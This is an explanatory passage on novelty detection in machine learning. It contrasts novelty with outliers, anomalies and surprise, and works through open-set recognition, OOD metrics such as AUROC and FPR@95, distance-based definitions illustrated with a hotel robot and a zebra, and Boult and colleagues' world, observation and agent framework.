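# Novelty relative to a learner: how unknown inputs differ from outliers, anomalies and surprises

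## Background: what a learner knows and what can be new to it

In the study of learning systems, novelty is a relation between an input and a learner. A learner (or agent) is any system, natural or artificial, whose responses depend on what it has learned from past inputs. An input is novel to a learner when nothing the learner knows accounts for it, so the same input can be novel to one learner and routine for another. Most technical work on novelty comes from machine learning, where the practical problem is to build programs that can detect inputs outside what they have learned.

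*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) describes a hotel robot that greets guests, an example borrowed from earlier work by Chen and Liu. When John walks in, the robot greets him by name because it has already learned his face. When a man it has never met walks in, it finds no match for his face, so it welcomes him to the hotel and asks for his name. He answers "David". The robot takes some pictures of him, stores them under that name and learns to recognise him from them. On his next visit it greets him by name. David is no longer new to the robot because it has learned his face.

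The robot's training data are the pictures it learned from. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, divides each training example into a list of numbers that describe the thing and a label that gives the correct answer. The robot's labels are names, and each name it has learned is a known class. Raw pixels work poorly for comparing faces because John by daylight and John by lamplight differ at almost every pixel. The robot therefore turns each image into a representation, a set of internal numbers (features) that ideally stay much the same for one face and differ between faces. It then uses the representation to compute a novelty score, which measures how far the new face is from the nearest known class. If the score is at or above a threshold, the robot treats the visitor as new.

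The robot asks John for his name again because he has shaved if the threshold is too low, and it greets David as John if the threshold is too high. Liu and colleagues identify both errors. They expect these errors to lead to bad reviews in a hotel, but note that a wrong identification by a self-driving car can be a matter of life and death.

### The closed-world assumption

Classical machine learning would not give the robot a threshold, because it makes the closed-world assumption that every class that appears in use also appeared in training. According to Zhou, this assumption makes complicated tasks easier to handle. It also lets engineers test a trained system simply, by holding back some labelled examples and counting how many the system gets right.

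The assumption fails in a hotel whenever a stranger walks in. Zhou's own example is a program that monitors a forest for disease through sensors among the trees. Nobody can list its classes in advance, because an insect pest new to the region may invade. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds two more examples: a lung-disease model whose training data predate COVID-19, and a self-driving car that encounters a deer or a hole in the road when its training classes included neither. Zhou argues that generating training examples for the missing classes works only where engineers know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how, and that in most practical tasks they don't.

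The error comes from the way a classifier picks a label. In the usual design, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, a feature extractor turns the input into a representation, and a second part turns the representation into one score for each known class. Many systems then use the softmax function to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. The class with the highest score becomes the answer. Suppose the robot knows three guests and David's face yields 2.1 for John, 0.4 for Maria and −1.3 for Ahmed, so the answer is John. If the scores were −5, −6 and −9, the answer would still be John, because the classifier only compares the known classes with each other and has no class for anybody else.

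### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution inputs

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from unknown ones. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) finds early versions of the task in evaluations of face recognition and credits Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal statement. An ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible representations among the known classes, so it assigns even a point far from every training example to one of them. An open-set classifier limits each known class to a bounded region and leaves the rest of the space unassigned. Scheirer and colleagues defined "open space risk" as the share of all the space assigned to known classes that lies far from any known data. Their training method minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training examples.

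Classifiers with a "reject option" abstain when their confidence is low, but they are not open-set classifiers because, as Geng and colleagues point out, they still assume that one of the known classes is correct. A robot using such a classifier might abstain when it can't tell John from his brother, whom it also knows, but it doesn't allow for someone it doesn't know, such as David.

Tasks also differ in how open they are. Geng and colleagues measure this as

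$$O^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,C_{train}}{C_{train} + C_{test}}}$$

where $C_{train}$ is the number of classes in training and $C_{test}$ the number in testing, known ones included. A common exercise with handwritten digits uses six of the ten digits for training and keeps the other four as unknowns, which gives $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or about 0.13. With all ten digits in training the value is 0 and the world is closed. The task is just as real for text. A chatbot has to notice requests outside its repertoire, and a program that attributes writings to authors has to separate the writers it knows from impostors, yet according to *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) many such systems still assume a closed world.

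Other researchers define the same problem by where the data come from. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. When the source changes but the correct labels stay the same, as when the hotel changes its lighting, the change is usually called covariate shift. When new classes arrive, as David did, it is called semantic shift. Most work on OOD detection is about new classes, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues observe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), so it is almost the same task as open-set recognition. The two communities differed mainly in how they built their tests. Open-set researchers split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD researchers used a second dataset as the unknown. Miyai, Yang and colleagues judge in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection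 and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) that the boundary between the two fields has effectively disappeared.

### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR@95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain that when one kind of input is much more common than the other, a detector can look accurate by always guessing the common kind. For example, if one visitor in a hundred is a stranger, a robot that labels every visitor as familiar is right 99% of the time.

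Researchers mostly report two other numbers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector gives a random unknown input a higher novelty score than a random known one. It needs no threshold, and 0.5 is guessing while 1 is perfect. FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better.

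Suppose the robot scores 20 visits by guests it knows and 5 visits by strangers. Seventeen of the known visits score 3 or less. The other three, in which the guest was in bad light or wore a hat, score 5, 7 and 9. The strangers' visits score 4, 6, 6, 8 and 10. The strictest whole-number threshold that still accepts 19 of the 20 known visits is 8.

| Stranger's novelty score | Known visits with a lower score (of 20) | Robot's verdict at threshold 8 |
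|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | known |
| 6 | 18 | known |
| 6 | 18 | known |
| 8 | 19 | new |
| 10 | 20 | new |

There are 100 ways to pair a stranger with a known visit, and the stranger has the higher score in 92 of them, so the AUROC is 0.92. But three of the five strangers pass as known guests, so the FPR@95 is 60%. The AUROC can be good while the FPR@95 is bad because AUROC averages over all pairs, most of them easy, whereas a few badly lit regulars are enough to raise the FPR@95 threshold.

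Real detectors show the same gap. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline detector on a network that had learned 100 classes of small photographs. Against cropped images from another dataset, the AUROC was 83.0%, but the detector accepted 67.8% of the unknown images at the 95% setting. Their own method raised the AUROC to 97.1% and reduced the share of unknown images accepted to 17.3%. Unknown images that closely resemble known classes are still hard to detect. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection, for photographs that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. They found 655, including a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on eight networks trained on the ImageNet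 classes, and the best FPR@95 was 64.4%.

Readers also have to check which group of inputs a paper uses to set the threshold for this figure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for agents that learn by trial and error, sets its threshold to catch at least 95% of the anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs that trigger the alarm. In the hotel, catching 95% of five strangers means catching all five. The threshold drops to 4 and three of the 20 known visits trigger the alarm, which gives 15% from the same scores that gave 60%. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of unknown inputs that a detector catches while raising false alarms on 5% of known ones, which would be 40% for the hotel. AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive.

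None of these numbers depends on how common strangers are, but the share of alarms that are false does. If strangers make 10 of 1,000 visits, the robot at its 95% setting will flag about 50 regulars and 4 strangers, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false.

### Novel, outlying, anomalous, surprising

A high score shows that an input stands out, but inputs can stand out for different reasons. An input is novel when nothing the learner knows accounts for it, under a stated measure of difference and threshold. An outlier is a data point that lies far from the bulk of a given dataset or is improbable under its distribution, though the learner may already know it well. An anomaly is an observation that somebody suspects came from a different process than the normal data, such as a fault. An event is surprising when it differs from what the learner expected in that context, even if every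 part is familiar.

Research papers often use these words interchangeably. Yang and colleagues report that the field commonly treats novelty detection and anomaly detection as one subject, and that the overlapping terms have confused both researchers and practitioners. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, held that something the agent has seen before may be surprising but is not novel. A year later, *AI Autonomy*, by the same group, listed the same case as a type of novelty called "contextual novelty".

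The distinction matters because each case calls for a different response. Yang and colleagues say that people who look for anomalies tend to regard them as errors, fraud or malice, while people who look for novelties want to keep them as material for learning. Outlier detection is often used to clean a dataset before training. If a strange reading in Zhou's forest is the first trace of an invading pest, the monitor should collect more examples and learn a new class. If it is a freak value, the monitor should discard it, and if it is the last signal from a sensor with a dying battery, somebody should repair the sensor. If it is a well-known disease in the wrong season, the forecast needs revising but the list of diseases does not. Discarding the pest's first readings would throw away the only examples of the new class, and learning from the broken sensor would add a disease that doesn't exist.

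The score alone isn't enough to choose the right response. After the hotel robot detects something new, it still has to work out what it is. Liu and colleagues propose that it ask a person with luggage for their name, ignore a person without luggage, and call an employee if the newcomer looks like an animal. To do this, the robot must already know about people, luggage and animals. When it can't tell what the newcomer is, it uses a default response, which in the 2021 paper is to do nothing or report to the staff.

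An anomaly detector is one general way to find members of a new class, but Zhou points out that it also flags odd members of known classes, and that in some data nothing separates the two groups. Zhou thinks it is reasonable in many real tasks to assume that members of a new class look more abnormal than odd members of known classes. Where this assumption fails, Zhou suggests looking for a different representation in which it holds.

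## How novelty is defined relative to what a learner knows

The hotel robot's test for strangers is one case of a general definition that Liu and colleagues give in *AI Autonomy*. When a new input $x'$ reaches a learner with $k$ known classes, the calculation has four steps:

1. The learner maps $x'$ to its representation $h(x')$. It already has the representations $h(D^1), \dots, h(D^k)$ of the training examples in each class.
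2. A function $\mu$ scores how far $h(x')$ lies from each class in turn.
3. The lowest of these $k$ scores becomes the novelty score of $x'$.
4. If the novelty score is greater than or equal to a threshold $\gamma$, the input counts as novel.

In symbols, the input is novel when

$$\min\{\mu(h(x'), h(D^1)), \dots, \mu(h(x'), h(D^k))\} \geq \gamma$$

The definition uses the minimum because an input needs to fit only one known class to be familiar. If it used the average, an ordinary horse would count as novel to any learner that knew both horses and cats.

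Liu and colleagues say that the choice of $\mu$ depends on the application. If the examples of each class follow a normal distribution, they suggest using the z-score, which is the distance from the class mean in standard deviations, or the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the z-score to several features.

Liu and colleagues define a novel instance as an input that reaches the threshold and can take a label from outside the training classes. A novel class is one that the learner later creates for some of these instances. In the 2021 version of the paper, the learner sorts its novel instances into clusters and makes each cluster a class, preferably with a person naming the classes.

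### One zebra and two learners

Suppose two learners represent an animal by its shoulder height alone, use z-scores and set $\gamma$ at 3. Learner A knows cats (mean 25 cm, standard deviation 3 cm) and dogs (mean 50 cm, standard deviation 10 cm). Learner B knows both of these and horses (mean 150 cm, standard deviation 10 cm). Both learners meet a zebra 130 cm tall.

For A, the zebra lies (130 − 25)/3 = 35 standard deviations from the cats and (130 − 50)/10 = 8 from the dogs. The smaller distance is 8, so the zebra is novel to A. For B, the zebra lies (150 − 130)/10 = 2 standard deviations from the horses, which is below the threshold, so B calls it a horse. The zebra and the settings are the same for both learners, and only their experience differs.

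B is wrong. The zebra is an unknown instance for B, but height can't separate it from a small horse. Suppose B gets a second feature, a stripe score from 0 for a plain coat to 100 for a boldly striped one, and the zebra scores 70. If the two features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is the square root of the sum of the two squared z-scores.

| Known class | Mean height (s.d.) | Zebra's z-score for height | Mean stripe score (s.d.) | Zebra's z-score for stripes | Combined distance |
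|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 25 (3) | 35 | 40 (20) | 1.5 | 35.0 |
| Dog | 50 (10) | 8 | 10 (5) | 12 | 14.4 |
| Horse | 150 (10) | 2 | 10 (5) | 12 | 12.2 |

The minimum distance is now 12.2, so the zebra is novel to B. B has seen the same animals as before but represents them differently. The choice of features matters as much as their number. With the stripe score alone, the nearest class would be cats, at a distance of 1.5, and B would classify the zebra as a cat.

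Whether an input is novel can also depend on how distance is measured. Suppose B again uses only height and meets a rabbit 15 cm tall. In z-scores, the rabbit is 3.3 from the cats and 3.5 from the dogs, so it is novel, while the zebra, at 2 from the horses, is not. If B instead measures in centimetres with a threshold of 15, the rabbit is only 10 cm from the average cat and is classified as a cat, while the zebra is 20 cm from the average horse and is novel. The results reverse because z-scores adjust for the spread of heights within each class, and horses vary in height much more than cats do.

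Finally, novelty depends on the threshold. At $\gamma = 2$, the zebra, which scores exactly 2 on height, becomes novel to B, but B also raises more false alarms. If horses' heights follow a bell curve, B rejects about 3 real horses in 1,000 at a threshold of 3 and about 46 at a threshold of 2. The false alarm rate for a given threshold also depends on the representation. When B uses both height and stripes, a horse has two ways to be unusual, so a threshold of 3 rejects about 11 in 1,000 if stripe scores also follow a bell curve.

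*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) defines novelty using much the same elements: a space of possible states, a measure of dissimilarity on that space (with a threshold, if the measure gives more than a yes or no) and a record of past observations. The designer can choose a measure that ignores differences irrelevant to the task.

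### How learning removes novelty and forgetting restores it

Whether an input is novel depends on when the learner meets it, because the record of observations grows. Suppose A is taught about zebras. It needs to see several, since one would give it a mean but no standard deviation. If those zebras average 130 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm, the next one, at 134 cm, is 0.5 standard deviations from the mean and is no longer novel. Something similar happens in brains. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, describe repetition suppression, in which neurons respond less and less to a stimulus as it recurs.

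In continual learning, a network learns its classes in batches, one after another. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) test their detector just before the network learns each new batch, and they count the classes in that batch as unknown. Once the network has learned those classes, they count them as known.

Learning about zebras also changes how A treats animals it has never seen. A horse of 150 cm used to score 10, its distance from the dogs, but it is now 2.5 from the zebras, so A classifies it as a zebra. ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026), in *TOOD*, measured this effect in a network that learned ten classes of small photographs in five batches. The representations of the old classes had barely moved, but the new classes had taken up space that used to be empty, so the median distance from unknown images to the nearest known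 ones shrank by about 28%.

Networks that learn in stages tend to forget what they learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2021) tested whether forgotten inputs become novel again. Networks were taught 200 classes of photographs, 20 at a time. Novelty detectors then had to distinguish test images that a network had once classified correctly but now got wrong from images of classes it had not yet learned. The detectors' error was mostly between 44% and 50%, where guessing gives 50%, so forgotten images had almost the same novelty scores as images of unlearned classes.

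The result was different when the eight batches came from separate datasets, including flowers, birds, cars and letters. Late in that sequence, the best detector separated forgotten images from unseen ones with an error below 5%. A forgotten image of a flower was still less novel to the network than an unseen photograph of a house number. How much novelty a forgotten class regains seems to depend on how closely it resembles the classes the network has not yet seen.

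An old class can become novel again while the network still labels it correctly. ElAraby and colleagues used a detector that gives familiar inputs high scores. The average score for images from the first batch fell from about 18 to 6 by the time the network had learned all five batches, while unknown images scored between 6 and 8. A threshold set after the first batch would reject the network's oldest classes, but its accuracy on them stayed high. This is because the label depends only on which class scores highest, and later training had lowered the old classes' scores without much changing their order. ElAraby and colleagues recovered most of the loss by recalibrating the scores batch by batch, without retraining, so the network still had much of the knowledge. Udayangani and colleagues found a related bias in another type of network, which mistook inputs from older classes for unknown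 ones more often than it did inputs from recent classes.

*AI Autonomy* cites a proof, set out at length in *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), that a network can't learn classes well in batches unless it is good at detecting, for each batch, which inputs don't belong to it. To choose among all its classes, the network has to find the right batch as well as the right class within it, so even an input from a known class has to count as novel relative to every other batch.

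### Berlyne's kinds of novelty

Psychologists classified novelty by memory and by features long before engineers needed to. According to Barto and colleagues' summary, D. E. Berlyne distinguished three kinds in 1960, based on how long ago the learner last met something. Novelty is complete if the learner has never met it, short-term if the learner hasn't met it in the last few minutes, and long-term if the learner hasn't met it for some intermediate time, such as a few days. Barto and colleagues connect these kinds to how fast a memory fades. If the hotel robot wiped its store of faces every Sunday, David would be novel to it every Monday. His first visit would be completely novel and his later visits would have long-term novelty, but the robot couldn't distinguish them because its memory would hold nothing about him in either case.

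Berlyne also distinguished absolute from relative novelty. A stimulus is absolutely novel if some of its features are new, and relatively novel if all its features are familiar but their combination or arrangement is new. Liu and colleagues use "absolute novelty" more broadly, for anything the agent has never seen. The zebra in the table is relatively novel. Its height is within the range of horses and its stripes are within the range of cats, so a detector that checked one feature at a time would not flag it. The minimum-distance rule does flag it, because the rule requires a single class to fit both features.

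Some measures count an input as novel only if it has new features. The Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen designed a "novelty filter" that separates the part of an input that some weighted sum of stored examples can reproduce from the remainder, which is the novelty. For example, if three numbers describe an animal's hooves, stripes and horns, a plain pony is (1, 0, 0) and a tabby cat is (0, 1, 0). If these two are the stored examples, a zebra, (1, 1, 0), has no novelty because it is their sum and the remainder is zero. A bongo, which is a striped antelope with horns, is (1, 1, 1), so its remainder is (0, 0, 1), representing the horns. Under the minimum-distance rule, however, the zebra could well be novel, because its ordinary distance from each stored animal is 1.

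Berlyne doubted that an adult ever meets anything wholly new. Someone who sees the tallest man they have seen yet can still place him on the familiar scale of height, and even a bizarre nonsense figure consists of lines, angles and curves that any adult has seen many times. Barto and colleagues think young children must be different, because they still have to establish these scales, and consider this a key issue for designers of artificial agents. In the zebra example, somebody gave B the stripe score, but a learner without such help would have to find out for itself that stripes are worth measuring.

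### Novelty as a relation, and what a learner can derive

People also know about things they have never encountered, and Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues account for this in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*. They define novelty as a relation between aspects of an environment and an agent's cognitive system, rather than a property of objects. Their example is a mass spectrometer, which identifies substances by the masses of their charged particles. It is novel to a diabetes patient who has never encountered one and can't derive any knowledge about it, but not to the doctor who uses it to analyse the patient's metabolites.

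They write the definition as $K \nvdash \nu$, which means that the agent can't derive $\nu$ from $K$. Here $\nu$ is some aspect of the environment, and $K$ is everything the agent knows, including facts, rules and the weights of its neural networks. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, works through the cases. Something is not novel if the agent has met it and remembers it, or has worked it out in advance. It is novel if the agent can't work it out at all. If the agent could work it out given enough time, but not in practice, Muhammad and colleagues count it as novel for practical purposes.

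If B is told, for instance, that a zebra is built like a horse and boldly striped, it can combine the heights of horses with a high stripe score and recognise the first zebra it meets. The zebra isn't novel by the derivation definition, but its distance from the nearest training examples is still 12.2. The two definitions agree again if B adds the derived pattern to its known classes before taking the minimum distance.

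The symbolic part of Goel and colleagues' agent reasons in first-order logic, where a search for a proof may run forever if no proof exists. The agent has to stop at some point, so whether it judges something novel also depends on how long it searches. Defining novelty as what the agent can't derive also counts many trivial things as novel, such as every new arrangement of trees. Goel and colleagues accept this and have the agent deal with a novelty only when its task requires it. In their test world, modelled on the game Minecraft, the agent has to build a pogo stick, and an unfamiliar "supplier" appears. They call a novelty prohibitive if the agent can't plan its task successfully without taking it into account, obstructive if it makes one of the agent's actions fail, beneficial if it allows a shorter plan, and a nuisance if it offers no such gain. These labels also depend on the agent,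 since the supplier could be prohibitive for an agent with no other source of materials and a nuisance for one that already has them.

An agent may be unable to derive a fact because its knowledge leaves the fact open or because it rules the fact out. *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (2026), a paper in logic, calls a fact a "novelty" if the agent's theory implies neither the fact nor its negation, and an "anomaly" if the theory implies the negation. "Anomaly" here has nothing to do with faults. A striped horse is a novelty to B if B has no rule about horses' coats, and an anomaly if B believes that all horses are plain.

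SAIL-ON, a US research programme on open-world novelty, defined novel situations as those that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions" in an agent's model of the world, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025). The paper gives examples from Monopoly. If the Boardwalk square changes from its normal blue to lime green, it becomes the only property of its colour. A player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them, so Boardwalk's owner can now build at once. A new kind of building, beside the usual houses and hotels, contradicts no explicit rule about houses or hotels, but it violates an implicit assumption if the agent treats its list of buildings as complete, as a closed-world learner does.

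The agent that Goel and colleagues describe can capture only novelties it can represent, and they do not consider agents that could extend what they can represent. B had the same limit before it had the stripe score. It recorded a height of 130 cm, and nothing in its representation showed that it had missed anything.

### Is relative novelty arbitrary?

Suppose the zebra is novel to B at a threshold of 2 but not at 3. A threshold of 0 makes everything novel, and a high enough threshold makes nothing novel. This might suggest that novelty is arbitrary and that researchers can get whatever result they like by choosing the threshold.

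But once the learner, the measure and the threshold are fixed, so is the verdict. The horses B has met have a certain mean height and standard deviation, and the zebra is 130 cm tall, so anyone who does the calculation gets 2. Likewise, a passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the track, and both are facts. Prijatelj and colleagues express the verdict as an indicator function. If $X_t$ is the set of events known at time $t$, the function is 1 for an event in the set and 0 for any other, and an event is novel at $t$ exactly when the function is 0.

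This reply moves the choice to the settings, so a critic can fairly ask what justifies them. Part of the justification is that some settings suit a given purpose better than others. With height as the only feature, a zebra and a horse that are both 130 cm tall get the same score, so no threshold will separate them. Anyone who needs to separate them has an objective reason to add a feature. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful it is to miss a zebra compared with wrongly flagging a horse as novel.

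Novelty also depends on the learner's purpose. A zebra's stripes matter to a vet, but a farmer who only wants to know which animals can jump a fence may do well to ignore them. Learners built for these two purposes can differ on whether the zebra is novel without either being wrong. A claim that an input is novel is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the learner, the measure and the threshold. Muhammad and colleagues notice that this omission is common in machine learning, where designers decide what is novel by comparing the test data with the training data and then expect the agent to classify the same inputs as novel. Whether it can do so depends partly on which differences it can detect.

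## New in the world, in the observations or to the agent

John has an identical twin who has never stayed at the hotel. When the twin walks in, he is a new guest, but the robot's camera records a face that matches John's. The twin is new in the world but not in the robot's observations. For this reason, *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty separately for the world, the observations and the agent.

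Boult and colleagues start with a world state $w_t$, a list of numbers that describes the part of the world relevant to the task at time $t$. The agent cannot access this state directly. A perceptual operator $P$ turns it into an observation, $x_t = P(w_t)$, which usually contains less information. The operator covers the sensors and any processing that happens before the agent receives the data, all of which counts as outside the agent. The agent's state recognition function $f_t$ then combines the observation with the agent's current internal state to produce a new internal state and an action. Some internal states may represent "this is novel". The set of these states is called $\mathcal{N}$, and it can be empty.

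They also keep a record, $E_t$, of every world state the agent has experienced. The record is stored outside the agent, separate from its memory, and only an oracle, an evaluator who knows the true state of the world, can consult it. Liu and colleagues' definition instead compared a new input with the learner's own representations of its training examples. Under the new definition, if a robot loses its stored faces, $E_t$ still includes every past guest.

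Two functions compare a new world state $\check{w}$ with the states on the record. $D_w$ compares the world states themselves, and $D_o$ compares the observations they produce. Both depend on the task, so two states that differ only in irrelevant ways can have a dissimilarity of zero. Each function has its own threshold. A state is a world novelty if

$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

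and an observation novelty if

$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_o(w, \check{w}) > \delta_o$$

An observation is an agent novelty if $f_t$ maps it to a state in $\mathcal{N}$ or can't map it to any internal state. This condition doesn't use a dissimilarity function.

For a robot that greets guests by name, $D_w$ could be 0 for the same person and 1 for a different one, while $D_o$ measures how much two pictures differ. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2021) applies the framework to scanned pages in much this way. The dataset's labels, such as who wrote each page, act as the oracle, and the agent receives only the image.

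### When the three verdicts disagree

Three yes-or-no verdicts give eight combinations. A later version of the paper, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), names all eight, and each has a counterpart in the hotel.

| World | Observation | Agent | Case in the hotel | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | new | new | David's first visit; the robot asks his name | unanimous |
| new | new | not new | David's first visit; the robot greets him as John | ignored |
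| new | not new | new | John's twin arrives after the robot has lost its stored faces; it asks his name | imperceptible |
| new | not new | not new | John's twin arrives; the robot greets him as John | imperceptible and ignored |
| not new | new | new | John arrives with a raindrop on the camera lens; the robot asks his name | faux |
| not new | new | not new | The same raindrop, but the robot greets John correctly | faux and ignored |
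| not new | not new | new | John arrives after the robot has lost its stored faces; it asks his name | faux |
| not new | not new | not new | John arrives and the robot greets him | no novelty |

The names help to locate a fault. If the robot greets David as John, it failed to use information that was in the picture, so a lower threshold or a better representation may help. If it greets the twin as John, no adjustment to the robot will help, because the picture doesn't show how the twin differs from John. The robot needs another source of information, such as a passport. Prijatelj and colleagues give similar examples from handwriting. A camera can't capture where a document was found or the microscopic makeup of its paper, though a human examiner may discover both by other means.

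False alarms divide in the same way. The raindrop is a problem with the camera and the lost faces are a problem with the robot's memory, but both make an old guest look new. Classes that a network has forgotten belong with the lost faces, because the network has encountered them before.

### Adding regret

A novelty may or may not matter to the task. Boult and colleagues measure this with regret, which they calculate after the agent has acted. It is the loss from the action the agent took, minus the loss from the best action available:

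$$R(w_t, a_t) = \ell(w_t, a_t) - \ell(w_t, a_t^*)$$

World regret measures how much worse the agent's action is than the best action given the truth, while observation regret measures how much worse it is than the best any agent could do from the same observations.

A managed novelty is a world novelty that causes almost no regret. If the robot's only job is to open the door, it can mistake David for John and still do the job perfectly. A handwritten page in an unfamiliar language is a managed novelty for an agent that copies text letter by letter, provided the letters are familiar.

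A nuisance novelty is one for which world regret and observation regret differ greatly. The twin is an example. Given a picture that matches John's, "John" was the best available guess, so the observation regret is zero, but the greeting was wrong, so the world regret is not. Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid such cases or to allow for them in the scoring. Otherwise a test penalises an agent for missing something that no agent could have detected with the same camera. (Goel and colleagues use "nuisance" differently, for a novelty that offers no gain in the agent's task.)

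### The CartPole study

Boult and colleagues applied their definitions to CartPole, a standard simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it from falling. The world state includes gravity, the masses of the cart and the pole, the pole's length, the force of a push (normally 10) and any constant sideways force on the cart (normally 0). The agent observes none of these directly, only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

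The agent is close to optimal but can't learn. Before each push, it simulates both options with a built-in model of the physics and chooses the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. The model's parameters, including gravity and push force, stay fixed at their values in the original world.

Ordinary distance between world states would have been a poor measure of dissimilarity here. It changes with the units, it ignores how much each variable affects the task, and it would count the same world as new whenever the pole started at a different angle. Boult and colleagues instead compare an old world $w$ with a new world $\check{w}$ as follows:

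1. They run the old world's agent in the new world and note each observation $\check{x}_t$ that it meets.
2. They set both worlds to match that observation, while each keeps its own gravity, forces and other hidden values. The function $M$ does this.
3. They apply the same push $a_t^*$, the best one according to the old world's agent, in both worlds and advance each by one step. The function $T$ does this.
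4. They square the difference between the two resulting observations, then average over the whole run and over different starting positions.

In symbols,

$$D_o(w, \check{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(P(T(M(w, \check{x}_t), a_t^*)) - P(T(M(\check{w}, \check{x}_t), a_t^*))\right)^2\right]$$

The result is the average error that the old world's agent makes when it predicts the new world. Two runs in the same world always score zero, wherever the pole starts.

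The dissimilarity rose as the true push force moved away from the value in the agent's model, and it rose in the same way for the sideways force. The agent still balanced the pole just as well when gravity, the pole's length or the push force changed, even though its simulations used the wrong values. It failed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole beyond the permitted angle. Its performance did, however, get worse as the sideways force increased.

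Boult and colleagues explain that a sideways force changes which push is better. If something is pushing the cart to the right, the agent should probably push left. A wrong value for gravity makes the agent's predictions inaccurate, but the agent uses them only to choose between two pushes, so the error is harmless if the agent still chooses the better one.

The push force is the clearest evidence that novelty and harm are separate, because changing it raised the dissimilarity without reducing performance. CartPole is a simple task with only two actions, so we can't infer from this study how often one occurs without the other in richer tasks. Regret also differs from harm. When the sideways force exceeds 10, the pole falls whatever the agent does, so the formula gives little or no regret.

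This separation creates a problem for test designers. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built a test on the video game Angry Birds in which the novelty affects every possible solution. They compare it to bowling on a lane that has become slippery. The agent also has to change its solution when the novelty arrives, so the trials are a good test of adaptation. But they make detection trivial, because the agent only has to check whether its old solution still works. Gamage and colleagues point out that testing detection properly would require separate trials in which the same solution works before and after the change.

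### A stranger greeted as John

Boult and colleagues state that an input is not an agent novelty if the agent assigns it to an incorrect known state. When the robot greets David as John, David is new in the world and in the picture, but not to the agent.

"Agent novelty" in this framework describes what the agent concluded, which can be wrong. This is why the result sounds odd when the robot knows nothing about David. Under Goel and colleagues' relational definition, David is novel to the robot whatever it calls him, because it can't derive anything about him from what it knows. The advantage of Boult and colleagues' version is that an evaluator can determine novelty from the agent's internal state, without working out what the agent could have derived.

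A closed-world classifier always returns a known class, so its set $\mathcal{N}$ of agent novelties is empty. A perfect agent that had already met everything would also report no novelties, so an evaluator can't tell complete knowledge from an inability to answer "none of these" by counting agent novelties. The evaluator has to compare the agent's verdicts with world or observation novelty, which requires the outside record.

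The agent can't list the novelties it has ignored. The robot may find out about David only when he objects to being called John. Even then, it can only approximate its own regret. Boult and colleagues note that the best decision on limited data can still turn out badly, so an agent may calculate regret when it did nothing wrong.

"Ignored" also covers successes. The robot that greets John correctly through a raindrop has ignored an observation novelty, and so has the CartPole agent that balances the pole under a different push force. The verdicts would be the same if either had failed, and only regret distinguishes success from failure.

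### Knowledge without experience

Under the relational view, a zebra isn't novel to a learner that can recognise its first zebra from a description. In Boult and colleagues' framework, that zebra is still a world novelty because it isn't in the record, and the learner has "ignored" it. The relational view therefore accounts better for knowledge gained without experience. But it yields only a single judgement of novelty, so it doesn't show whether a failure came from the agent's sensors or from its knowledge.

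*NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents, distinguishes novelty from a transformation, which turns one environment into another. The same transformation may be a novelty for some agents and not for others. If a transformation flips the layout of the environment, an agent that relies on a fixed layout encounters novelty, but one that navigates with LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) may not. Boult and colleagues would class the flip as a world novelty for both agents, provided the agents had the same history and the layout mattered to their task. The agents would differ in their verdicts and their regret.

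### Novelty as a change to the environment

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes novelty without reference to any agent's experience. It divides an environment into four parts and defines a novelty as a transformation of at least one of them. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle that was built for shallow coastal water and enters a new region.

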